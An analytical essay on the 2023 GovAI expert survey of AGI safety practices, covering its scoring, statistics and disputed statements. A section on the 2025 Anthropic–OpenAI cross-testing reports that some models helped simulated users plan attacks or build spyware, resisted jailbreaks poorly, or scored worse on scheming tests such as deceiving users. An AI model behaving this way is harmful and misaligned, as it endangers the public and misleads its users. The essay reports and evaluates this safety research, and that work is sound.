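This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a first step. Fifty statements as long as the second version above would have taken far longer to answer, and many respondents would have been judging details that nobody had worked out yet. Its weakness is that people disagree about details. If a lab and a regulator both support audits but each insists on choosing the auditor, their agreement in principle won't get an audit done. The survey can show that a practice is worth developing, but the experts might not back the version that someone eventually writes.

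The second evaluator had a different worry, which *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* summarises. Schuett and colleagues took some practices from the labs, and lab staff then rated them. People at a company that already used red teams, for example, might well think that companies should use them.

The ratings don't support the simplest form of this worry. Labs were already evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, but lab respondents rated the statement recommending this almost the same as other respondents did, with mean scores of 1.92 and 1.91. Lab respondents also favored a board risk committee more strongly than the others did, although none of the labs appeared to have one at the time.

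The evaluator's point holds better for the list as a whole. Companies tend to adopt the practices that are easiest to live with, so a list that starts from what they already do will include many that are easy to agree with. None of the fifty statements was that labs should stop trying to build AGI, or even limit the size of their models.

### What the respondents would have added

At the end of the questionnaire, respondents could suggest practices that were missing. Schuett and colleagues counted fifty suggestions, which they rephrased to protect respondents' anonymity. The true number is slightly lower, because the suggestion that labs should produce realistic models of catastrophic risks from advanced AI appears twice in nearly identical form. A few others add detail to statements already in the survey. For example, one respondent wanted labs to register big training runs in advance and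 to include the amount of computing power, the data and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

Only two ideas came from more than one person, and each came from two. One was an internal review board. The other was a "merge and assist" clause, which OpenAI had put in its charter. Under such a clause, a lab promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Several respondents also wanted labs to be able to put the benefit of society above profit. Their suggestions included a board of directors with that mandate and expertise in AI safety, and measures to avoid lawsuits over lost profits.

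Other suggestions were that labs should adequately protect whistleblowers, and that they should encourage internal criticism and check whether they were succeeding. Schuett and colleagues list culture among the areas their statements covered, but there was a gap, since none of the fifty was about what happens to an employee who raises a concern.

Many of the suggestions were about openness. Respondents wanted labs to disclose where their training data came from, the working conditions of the people who produced it and the environmental impact of their models. One respondent proposed an annual report comparing the effects a lab had predicted with those that occurred. Another wanted labs to track and report how far their models could automate AI research and development. None of the original statements specifically mentioned this ability, although a model that had it might speed up the development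 of its successors.

Some respondents wanted the public to have a say as well, for instance through citizen assemblies on how much risk is acceptable. Others wanted labs to coordinate on audits and incident reporting, or to tell each other how much computing power they had so that nobody overestimated a rival.

The technical proposals went furthest beyond the original list. One was to consider a cap on model size. Another was to replace a single growing model with a group of smaller ones that communicate in English, so that investigators could read the logs after an accident. A respondent also suggested that labs keep the option of switching to narrower products in case AGI proves impossible to build safely. Another suggestion was that labs limit possible harms to AI systems themselves, in case some turn out to be sentient. Nobody rated any of these ideas, so the survey doesn't show whether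 other experts would support them.

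## Scoring the answers and reading the near-universal agreement

Schuett and colleagues include "I don't know" answers when calculating the percentage of respondents who agreed, but exclude them from the mean score. This makes a large difference to the results for a few statements.

Pre-deployment risk assessment had the highest mean score in the survey. Forty-seven respondents strongly agreed, three somewhat agreed and one was neutral, which gives 97 points across 51 people, or a mean of 1.90. Nobody answered "I don't know", so the agreement share and the mean score cover the same people.

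The result for enterprise risk management is harder to interpret because 13 of the 51 respondents said they didn't know. Of the other 38, 14 strongly agreed, 15 somewhat agreed, 6 were neutral, 1 somewhat disagreed and 2 strongly disagreed. Their answers total 28 + 15 − 1 − 4 = 38 points, so the mean score is exactly 1.00. The mean excludes the "don't know" answers, but the agreement share includes them in its denominator, which makes it 29 out of 51, or 57%. Without them it would be 29 out of 38, or 76%.

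Both percentages are correct. The lower one is the share of all respondents who supported the practice, and the higher one is the share among those who felt able to judge it. Only three people opposed it, though the published 57% is easy to misread as meaning that 43% did.

| Statement | Answered | Agreed | "I don't know" | Agreement share | Share without "I don't know" | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
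| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 51 | 50 | 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Security standards | 51 | 40 | 7 | 78.4% | 90.9% | 1.48 |
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 29 | 13 | 56.9% | 76.3% | 1.00 |
| Notify other labs | 38 | 16 | 6 | 42.1% | 50.0% | 0.44 |

The choice of measure can also change a statement's rank considerably. Compliance with information security standards ranks 21st of 50 by mean score but joint 40th by agreement share, because seven respondents answered "I don't know".

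If the "I don't know" answers are left out, 16 of the remaining 32 people (50%) agreed with the statement on notifying other labs, one short of a majority. If the 11 neutral answers are left out too, 16 of 21 (76%) agreed. These figures and the published 42% are all arithmetically correct, but 42% is the best one to cite because it uses the same rule as the published shares for the other 49 statements.

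Averaging the answers also treats the steps on the scale as equal, so moving from "neither" to "somewhat agree" adds one point, as does moving from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". Nobody knows whether respondents saw the steps that way, and the assumption affects how some statements rank. Releasing models in stages has a higher mean score than not open-sourcing unsafe ones (1.33 against 1.25), because more people agreed with it and fewer disagreed. But 29 people strongly agreed with not open-sourcing unsafe models, and only 25 with staged release. Schuett and colleagues sort one of their main charts by strong agreement and the other by mean score, so the statements appear in different orders.

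### Optional statements

Respondents gave 755 of a possible 1,020 answers to the twenty optional statements, skipping about a quarter. Each statement received between 36 and 39 answers.

Having 38 answers instead of 51 increases the margin of error by only about a sixth. The bigger problem is that respondents chose which of these statements to answer. They may have skipped statements they found boring or unclear, or run out of patience. A statement's agreement share leaves out people who skipped it but counts "I don't know" answers, which lower it.

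The skipping was also uneven across sectors. One optional statement was about having a plan for security incidents, and nobody answered it with "I don't know". The paper's sector comparison includes answers to it from 22 of the 25 lab respondents but only 14 of the 22 people it compares them with. Lab respondents were 49% of the whole sample and 56% of those who answered this statement, so the optional results lean slightly more towards the labs than the compulsory ones do.

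### The plan and the data

Schuett and colleagues pre-registered the survey by filing a plan for the study and its analysis on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository. Readers can therefore see which results the researchers had planned to calculate and which they added later. This guards against a common problem in survey research, where researchers try many analyses and report the most striking one.

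Schuett and colleagues say they mostly followed the plan and list where they didn't. They dropped a regression analysis of sector and gender because the sample was too small. They also dropped a statistical test because another planned test suited the data better. They added some headline figures, including the number of statements that won a majority, so the well-known result that 49 of the 50 statements had majority support comes from an unplanned analysis. This is a minor issue because counting majorities is an obvious step and leaves little room for manipulation.

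As planned, the researchers also looked for camps among the respondents. They used k-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that members of each group have similar answers. They removed respondents with missing demographic data, put all the variables on a common scale and tried every number of groups from two to ten. Four groups fit best by two standard criteria, but they were poorly separated. The survey therefore shows no sign of distinct camps, such as enthusiasts and sceptics.

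This is weak evidence that no such blocks exist, because the analysis covered at most 46 people, who had rated up to fifty statements each. The other five respondents had not given their gender. The common scale can also exaggerate mild differences of opinion when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Across all 51 respondents, the one person who was neutral on pre-deployment risk assessment is more than five standard deviations below the average.

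The survey questions, analysis code and data are also on OSF, though the data leave out the demographic answers and written comments. The deposit is titled *2023 expert survey of AGI safety and governance practices* (Dreksler, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2023) and lists the same seven researchers as the paper, in a different order.

The paper's tables code "I don't know" as −88, so anyone reusing the data needs to remove those answers before averaging. Otherwise, enterprise risk management gets a mean score of −21.7. The table of mean scores also swaps the respondent numbers for bug bounty programmes and publishing an alignment strategy, and those for staged deployment and background checks. The table of raw counts has the correct numbers.

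### How much agreement there was

The average of the 50 mean scores is 1.39, a bit less than halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". For 49 of the 50 statements, more than half of those who answered agreed, and for 28 of them, more than half *strongly* agreed. Exactly half, 19 of 38 people, strongly agreed with each of three other statements.

Adding up the raw counts for all fifty statements gives the distribution of every answer in the survey:

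| Answer | Number | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1,284 | 56.2% |
| Somewhat agree | 677 | 29.6% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 123 | 5.4% |
| Somewhat disagree | 60 | 2.6% |
| Strongly disagree | 43 | 1.9% |
| I don't know | 98 | 4.3% |
| Total | 2,285 | 100% |

Only 103 of the 2,285 answers (4.5%) expressed disagreement. The average respondent answered about 45 statements, agreeing with 38 and disagreeing with two.

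By this count, 85.8% of all answers were in agreement, slightly more than the 85.2% that Schuett and colleagues report. They calculated a percentage for each of the fifty statements and then averaged them, which gives an optional statement with 37 answers the same weight as a compulsory one with 51. Using the same method, they report 4.6% disagreement.

At most 16 of the 51 respondents, far fewer than 85%, can have agreed with all fifty statements, because only 16 agreed that labs should notify each other. The real number is probably lower. Schuett and colleagues go too far when they write that there is a consensus "in favor of an entire portfolio" of practices. Respondents rated the practices one at a time and never had to consider what it would take for a lab to do all of them at once.

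The figure of 98% has two meanings in the paper. It is the share of statements that had majority support (49 of 50), and seven statements each had the agreement of 98% of respondents (50 of 51). Those seven are the five mentioned in the abstract (risk assessments, dangerous capability evaluations, model audits, safety restrictions and red teaming), plus monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it.

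All seven are compulsory statements, partly because of how the percentages work out. Three optional statements (incident response plans, evaluations after deployment and protection against espionage) also had just one person who didn't agree, but their agreement shares are about 97% because only 37, 38 or 39 people answered them, compared with 51 for the compulsory ones. It would be fairer to say that only one person didn't agree on each of ten statements.

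Seven statements drew no disagreement, but only three of them are in the 98% group: risk assessments, capability evaluations and safety restrictions. The other four are that a significant fraction of a lab's employees should work on safety, and that labs should publish their alignment strategy, share security information with each other, and check who their customers are. Only 87% agreed with the statement on checking customers, because four people were neutral and one didn't know. That statement and the ones on sharing security information and publishing an alignment strategy were also optional, so fewer people had the chance to object.

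### What the top of the list can bear

These are the ten statements with the highest mean scores:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Don't know | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.11 |
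| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| Safety restrictions | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Red teaming | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| Monitor systems and their uses | 40 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| Alignment techniques | 42 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.47 |
| Security incident response plan (optional) | 31 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.35 |
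| Post-deployment evaluations (optional) | 29 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| Report safety incidents | 39 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.45 |

The scale is too short to rank these ten statements. Someone who considered risk assessments vital and red teaming merely very useful would probably have ticked "strongly agree" for both, since that was the highest answer available. When answers crowd at the top of the scale, it stops separating the statements, which is called a ceiling effect. For all ten statements, at least three quarters of the people with an opinion strongly agreed. Across the whole survey, the median answer was "strongly agree" for 33 of the 50 statements.

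Answers about pre-deployment risk assessment were tightly clustered, with a variance (a measure of how far answers spread around their average) of 0.13. The variance was 1.36 for the statement that labs should avoid sudden jumps in capability, where respondents used the whole scale.

When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the variance depends on one or two people. Safety restrictions and red teaming each received 42 strong and 8 moderate agreements. The one remaining answer was "neither" for safety restrictions and "strongly disagree" for red teaming. That difference raises the variance from 0.20 to 0.42 and accounts for the entire gap between the two mean scores.

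The order is just as fragile. A statement answered by all 51 people can score at most 102 points. Model audits and safety restrictions scored 92 each, red teaming scored 90, and monitoring and alignment techniques scored 89 each. If the one person who strongly disagreed with the statement on alignment techniques had strongly agreed instead, that statement would have gained four points and moved from seventh place to third.

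Confidence intervals are the usual way to judge such gaps. The standard error of a mean is √(variance / number of answers), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For pre-deployment risk assessment, in first place, the interval is 1.80 to 2.00. Its unrounded upper end is slightly above 2, which is impossible and another symptom of the ceiling. For alignment techniques, in seventh place, the interval is 1.56 to 1.93. The first-place interval overlaps with that of every statement down to sixteenth place. The seventeenth, on increasing outside scrutiny as models become more capable, is the first whose interval lies entirely below it.

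Overlap is only a rough guide, because the same people rated every statement. A better test would compare each person's two ratings, but this isn't possible from the published tables. If people's ratings of risk assessments and alignment techniques were uncorrelated, the gap between the two means would be about 1.4 standard errors. If the ratings were as positively correlated as possible, it would be 2.7. The usual threshold for a comparison chosen in advance is two, so the difference between first and seventh place could conceivably be more than chance. But fifty statements make 1,225 possible pairs, and some of them will pass that threshold by luck.

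So the top of the list is best read as a group of practices with very high support, in no particular order. Larger gaps in score can show real differences in support. For example, pre-deployment risk assessment clearly had stronger support than enterprise risk management, whose interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.34.

### How precise is 98%?

Agreement shares near 100% need a different confidence interval from the textbook one, which is the observed share plus or minus a margin. For 50 out of 51, the textbook formula gives a range from 94% to 102%, but a share can't exceed 100%.

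Wilson's method avoids this by including every true share that would make a result of 98.0% unsurprising. If the true share were 89.7%, the result from a random sample of 51 people would have a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, so 98.0% would be 1.96 standard errors too high, which is just at the limit. The method therefore rules out any lower share. The same calculation for higher shares gives an upper limit of about 99.7%, so the interval runs from about 90% to 99.7%.

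The calculation assumes a random sample, which GovAI didn't have, but the interval is still useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Even with a perfect random sample of this size, this result would be consistent with anywhere from one expert in three hundred to one in ten not agreeing. The difference between 98% and 96% is a single respondent, which is too few to support any conclusion.

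### The lone dissenters

Seven of the sixteen highest-rated statements have exactly one "strongly disagree" each, and the other nine have none. The seven cover red teaming, alignment techniques, incident reporting, internal review before publication, risk assessment before training, protection against espionage and pausing the development of dangerous models. These answers might all come from one respondent, either a contrarian or someone who misread the scale and ticked the wrong end throughout.

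The published results by gender show that different people strongly disagreed with alignment techniques and red teaming. A "strongly disagree" answer scores four points below the maximum. On alignment techniques, all 14 women strongly agreed, and the five people who didn't give their gender lost only one point between them, so the person who strongly disagreed must be a man. On red teaming, the 32 men together fell five points short of the maximum. If one of them had strongly disagreed, the standard error for men would have been well above the published 0.07, so the person who strongly disagreed was not a man.

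Applying the same arithmetic to the other five statements shows that two people could also account for all seven strong disagreements. These tables don't show whether there were only two. Both numbers are small, but the difference affects how to read the results. Seven critics would suggest that many respondents had one firm objection each, while two would suggest that nearly everyone else was comfortable with all of these practices.

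### What respondents agreed to

A respondent who agrees that labs should commission external red teams might mean that red teaming is worth doing, that the law should require it, or that labs should do it before anything else on the list. They might also be approving of something labs already do.

GovAI asked only whether labs *should* do it, which comes closest to asking whether it is worth doing, leaving cost aside.

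The survey didn't cover legal requirements. Someone can consistently think that every lab should commission red teams and that a law forcing them to would be premature, for instance because nobody has defined what a good red team is. Anyone who cites the 98% in support of a law needs a separate argument for making red teaming compulsory.

The mean score measures how firmly respondents agreed with a practice, but it looks like a measure of importance, so a more common mistake is to read it as a ranking of priorities. A respondent could strongly agree that labs need a plan for responding to cyberattacks because this is obvious and cheap, and only somewhat agree with a more ambitious measure that would reduce risk far more. If GovAI had asked respondents to divide a fixed budget among the practices, the order might have been quite different.

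The questionnaire didn't ask whether labs were already following each practice. Schuett and colleagues checked this separately, using public information. They found that red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so agreeing with it largely meant approving of the status quo. They found no public information about whether labs assessed risks before training, a practice 94% of respondents supported. Similar levels of agreement could therefore mean that labs should continue what they were doing or that they should start doing something new.

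This distinction underlies one of the sharper criticisms of the paper. Schuett and colleagues write that their findings suggest labs "need to improve their risk management practices". An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* had some sympathy for the claim but found it difficult to see how it followed from the results. The evaluator is right that it doesn't follow from the ratings alone, because they don't show whether labs were already following the practices. But 30 of 37 respondents said that labs should have a board risk committee, and Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had one. This makes a reasonable case for a gap, although a lab could have a committee without announcing it.

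The other evaluator made the broader point that agreement "could indicate a host of different things" and wanted the paper's stated results to include more of these caveats (*Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*). This seems fair. Schuett and colleagues do say in their limitations section that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice are still open. But many readers will only see the summary, and their blog post mentions "overwhelming support" without that qualification. The phrase is accurate for the top of the list if it means that these 51 people overwhelmingly agreed that labs should do these things in some form.

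## Reading the contested and uncertain statements

Five of the fifty statements had less than 60% agreement, but on each of these, more respondents were neutral or didn't know than disagreed.

Only 20 of 36 respondents (55.6%) agreed that, before deploying a powerful model, labs should notify the people it will harm. Two disagreed, six were neutral, and eight didn't know, so the low agreement reflects uncertainty more than opposition.

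The table below covers the five statements with the lowest mean scores and the five with the most disagreement. Three statements are in both groups. The table also includes enterprise risk management for comparison.

| Statement | Answered | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid capability jumps | 37 | 21.6% | 35.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
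| Scrutiny by rival labs | 39 | 17.9% | 41.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 51 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 2.0% | 13.7% | 0% |
| Treat updates like new models | 51 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 3.9% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Notify other labs | 38 | 10.5% | 31.6% | 28.9% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Notify a state actor | 51 | 25.5% | 47.1% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Notify affected parties | 36 | 22.2% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
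| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 27.5% | 29.4% | 11.8% | 5.9% | 25.5% |

Enterprise risk management and avoiding capability jumps each drew about 57% agreement. But 16.2% of respondents disagreed with avoiding capability jumps, while only 5.9% disagreed with enterprise risk management, where unfamiliar jargon led more people to answer "I don't know".

It also helps to break down a low mean score, since neutral answers and mild agreement lower it as well as disagreement. Compared with a "strongly agree", each "somewhat agree" loses one point, each neutral answer two, each "somewhat disagree" three and each "strongly disagree" four. On notifying other labs, the 32 people who didn't answer "I don't know" gave 14 of a possible 64 points. Of the 50 points lost, 22 come from neutral answers, 16 from disagreement and 12 from mild agreement. On open-sourcing, 38 of a possible 102 points were lost,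 22 of them through disagreement.

Respondents were unevenly divided on open-sourcing and lukewarm on notifying other labs. Of 51 respondents, 43 (84%) agreed that labs shouldn't open-source powerful models without showing that this is safe, including 29 who strongly agreed. Seven disagreed, and only one was neutral. On notifying other labs, only four of 38 strongly agreed, and the share of neutral answers was the highest in the survey.

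The order of the disputed statements means little because so few people disagreed with each. Avoiding capability jumps had the highest share of disagreement, with six dissenters out of 37. If one of the six had been neutral, the share would have dropped to 13.5%, just below the shares for open-sourcing and updates, which had seven dissenters each. The statement on jumps was also optional, and 14 people skipped it. Depending on what those 14 thought, between 12% and 39% of all 51 respondents disagreed with it.

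Few of the dissenters felt strongly. Nobody strongly disagreed with treating updates like new models, and at most two people strongly disagreed with any other statement in the table. Three people strongly disagreed with the statement on complying with information security standards, the most for any statement in the survey, although it isn't usually considered controversial.

Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons, although they offer a few guesses. The arguments below come from GovAI's workshop, later publications and the wording of the statements. Respondents could have had these reasons, but nobody knows how many did.

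### Avoiding capability jumps

Under this statement, labs "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models". The argument for this is that a lab learns a lot about a model's safety by watching people use similar models. In 2025, Anthropic tested several OpenAI models that were already on the market. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) took some reassurance from the models having been in use for some time, which made further major surprises unlikely.

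A lab that releases a model far ahead of everything else has no such record and must rely on its tests. Bowman and colleagues call the science of testing models for alignment "new and far from mature". Increasing capability in smaller steps would give a lab a chance to find what its tests had missed before the risks grew.

New techniques can also make a model both more capable and harder to check. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* gives the example of recurrent depth, where a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers.

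The main objection is that a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models in the same exercise and reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to do best across the safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). It also claims that GPT-5, launched that August, was much better at resisting misuse. A ban based on capability alone could keep customers on an older model that is easier to abuse.

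Competition is another reason to disagree. Participants in GovAI's workshop named the incentive to race as an obstacle to best practices and summed it up as "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will". Someone who believes this would expect a cautious lab to lose its lead to a careless one.

The rule also lets the lab release its model once a rival releases an equally strong one, even if the lab has learned nothing new about its model's safety. Until then, the lab may keep training the model and using it internally, because the statement restricts only deployment.

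Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that by September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for greater caution, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Slower development would make big jumps less likely, but it is different from withholding a finished model because it is too far ahead.

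### Scrutiny by rival labs

The survey statement is that labs should let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in June and early July 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests.

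Most of Anthropic's effort went into an automated tester based on Claude. It invented situations, played the user in long conversations with each model and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, blind to the model's identity in nearly all cases. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as developing spyware or planning an attack on a sporting event, when the models' instructions encouraged cooperation. In most cases a direct request was enough. The o3 model matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most of the tests.

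OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of whether models make up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

These results support the case for letting rivals test a company's models. Bowman and colleagues argue that companies do much of this research internally and publish it late or never, which leaves blind spots, and that no single team can think of every useful test. OpenAI says some of Anthropic's tests covered areas outside its own priorities. But it also says the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, so the exercise may have done more to confirm known problems than to find new ones.

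Rivals also have trouble testing each other fairly. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because the model didn't work well with Anthropic's tools. OpenAI had built one set of tests from attacks that worked on its own models, so those tests could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

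The biggest objection is probably secrecy. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One precaution under discussion was to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. A company with this worry is unlikely to invite a rival to examine an unreleased model. It could restrict what the rival sees, but one of Reuters' sources said that the information that labs want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

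Secrecy may not explain the survey result, because lab respondents rated this practice higher than other respondents did, although the difference wasn't significant. The statement also doesn't define "scrutinize", which could mean anything from sending questions through an API to inspecting the model's internals. That ambiguity may be why seven of the 39 people who responded to the statement said they didn't know.

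The 2025 exercise fell short of the survey statement because it covered only models that were already public. OpenAI launched GPT-5 after the tests but before the results came out. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies were negotiating a more formal, legally binding agreement. Each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models and would not keep the data. The agreement would not require either company to show the other a model before release.

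### Withholding open release

Once people have downloaded an open-source model, the developer can't take it back or make them install a safer version. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can also leave out the developer's filters. Bowman and colleagues, who tested models with some such filters relaxed, point out that in real products the filters may block much of the misuse they observed. Without filters, safety depends on the model's own training, and the results for GPT-4.1, which was not an open model, show how unreliable that training can be.

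Openness has safety benefits too. Independent researchers can study an open model without asking its developer for permission, and they can see more of it. For example, Anthropic's testers couldn't read o3's private reasoning, but they could have if they had run the model themselves. Openness also makes it harder for a few companies to control who uses the technology.

Someone who values these benefits might object to the burden of proof in the statement. It says labs should keep a model closed "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe", but doesn't specify who judges this or what counts as safe enough. No set of tests can show that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for a model. Depending on how strict the judge is, the condition could therefore amount to a ban or allow the release of almost any model.

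Schuett and colleagues suspect that support for open-sourcing limits, staged release and API access was only moderate because the statements were too general, and the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances. This may well be true of API access, where four people were neutral and four answered "I don't know". The explanation fits open-sourcing poorly. If respondents had found that statement too vague, more of them would probably have chosen one of those two answers, but only one of the 51 did.

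The survey also treated open and closed release as the only options. One respondent suggested responsible AI licences and other practices that allow "degrees of openness". Under such a licence, people can download a model but promise not to use it in certain ways. This gives the developer grounds to sue someone who breaks the terms but doesn't physically stop them. Another respondent wanted tighter restrictions, with even API access limited to approved applications.

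When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used APIs and kept their models on their own servers. The deal they discussed in 2026 would have worked the same way. This is compatible with the survey statement, but it doesn't answer the harder question of what a developer that wants to publish a model should have to prove.

### Repeating the risk assessment after updates

Of the 51 respondents, 50 wanted labs to assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it, but only 41 agreed that labs should treat a significant update like a new model and repeat the assessment. So at least nine people supported the first assessment but did not endorse repeating it.

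There is a strong safety argument for repeating the assessment after an update, because small changes can have surprising effects. OpenAI tested the Claude models with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on tests for scheming, such as deceiving its users, although one might expect a model to behave more safely when it has time to think. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models also resisted better with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on or off only changes a setting, whereas fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes the model itself, so an assessment of the old version may no longer apply.

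The objection is that a full assessment would be disproportionate for some updates. The statement covers "significant" updates and gives additional fine-tuning as an example, but labs can fine-tune a model for minor reasons, such as changing its tone. And if a lab trains a model to resist a new jailbreak, repeating the full assessment would leave users with the vulnerable version for longer. A lab could reasonably run a few targeted tests after a small fix and save the full assessment for larger updates, such as one that lets the model control a computer.

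The seven dissenters all chose "somewhat disagree", which would fit an objection to the amount of work. Schuett and colleagues don't suggest an explanation.

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that by November 2026, companies were investing in internal tests they could use throughout development, instead of relying only on a final check before launch. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had set up in-house frameworks to assess models before and after release. These frameworks make it easier to check an update, but their existence doesn't show that the companies repeat the whole risk assessment for each update.

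The quality of the repeated test also matters. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Such a test could miss an update that made the model more likely to give in to pressure over twenty messages.

### Notifying governments and other labs

A government that knows about a powerful model in advance can prepare for it. If the model is unusually good at finding security holes, for instance, a cybersecurity agency could warn hospitals and power companies before criminals get access. Government specialists also need to know a model exists before they can ask to test it ahead of its release. OpenAI says independent evaluators such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are particularly valuable for making tests more standardised. One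 survey respondent wanted labs to go further and demonstrate their models' capabilities to policymakers and the public before deployment.

Labs have a legal reason to hesitate to notify the government. Participants in GovAI's workshop pointed out that if a lab identifies and discloses a risk, the information could later be used as evidence against it in court. Notice may also achieve little if the government can't act on it, but if the government can block the release, the duty to notify becomes a licensing system, which is a much bigger step.

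A similar statement concerns registering large training runs with a state actor. Schuett and colleagues deliberately left open which state actor, and they suspect that respondents were unsure which would be appropriate. The statement on notifying governments uses almost the same phrase, so their guess could apply there too. But only three of 51 people answered "I don't know" to it, while 24 somewhat agreed. If respondents were unsure who should be notified, most of them seem to have expressed this through milder support. One respondent suggested that labs instead report to an international non-governmental organisation committed to human rights and democratic values.

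Notifying other labs is harder to justify. The best argument for it is that labs may rush because they overestimate how close a competitor is to a release, and reliable information would reduce that pressure. Advance notice would also give them time to prepare for new kinds of misuse. However, a lab could respond to the notice by launching its own system sooner. Antitrust law may be another obstacle, since workshop participants raised it as a concern for practices that involve cooperation between labs.

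Schuett and colleagues suggest that respondents may have considered these notifications infeasible. They argue that the practice may be more feasible than people expect, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. They think this is unlikely to be a coincidence, but admit that it could be. Even if it wasn't, either company could have heard about the other's plans through rumours or shared customers. The shared release date is weak evidence that either company notified the other, and no evidence that it did so for safety.

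A simpler explanation for the high share of neutral answers may be that some respondents thought telling a competitor about a release was feasible and harmless but wouldn't make anyone safer.

In 2026, Altman supported a formal process for disclosing significant AI incidents to the government, according to Mint. Officials would learn about a problem after it occurred, whereas the survey statement is about warning them before a release. The testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have required advance notice to a competitor either, because it covered models already on sale.

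### Aim, wording or feasibility

The survey didn't collect reasons, but the answers to related statements rule some out. For example, six people disagreed with scrutiny by rival labs. Only one person in the survey didn't agree with third-party model audits, so at least five of those six wanted outsiders to examine models before release. They must have objected to rivals doing it, or to some other detail.

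The same reasoning applies to the other disputed statements. The last column below gives the smallest number of dissenters who could have agreed with the related practice.

| Disputed statement | Disagreed | Related statement | Agreed with the related statement | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat updates like new models | 7 | Pre-deployment risk assessment | 50 of 51 | 6 |
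| No unsafe open-sourcing | 7 | Safety restrictions | 50 of 51 | 6 |
| Scrutiny by rival labs | 6 | Third-party model audits | 50 of 51 | 5 |
| Notify a state actor | 5 | Report safety incidents | 49 of 51 | 3 |
| Notify other labs | 5 | Report safety incidents | 49 of 51 | 3 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 6 | Pausing training of dangerous models | 47 of 51 | 2 |

The dispute over updates is the easiest to classify. At least six of the seven dissenters wanted labs to assess risks before deployment, so they probably objected to the workload or the broad wording, though it is hard to tell which. Most of them might have agreed with a statement that scaled the assessment to the size of the update.

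The disagreement over scrutiny by rival labs also seems to be about feasibility, since nearly all the dissenters accepted outside audits. Concern about secrecy is a less certain explanation. Some dissenters may have thought competitors would be biased judges, and the vague wording may have put off the seven people who answered "I don't know".

Disagreement about notifying governments probably reflected both the statement's wording and the practical difficulties. At least three of the five respondents who disagreed still agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs, so they didn't oppose all reporting to the authorities. At least three of those who disagreed with notifying other labs also supported reporting accidents and near misses, but the 11 neutral respondents outnumbered those who disagreed. The neutral respondents may have doubted that notifying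 other labs would achieve much, which would be a mild objection to the aim.

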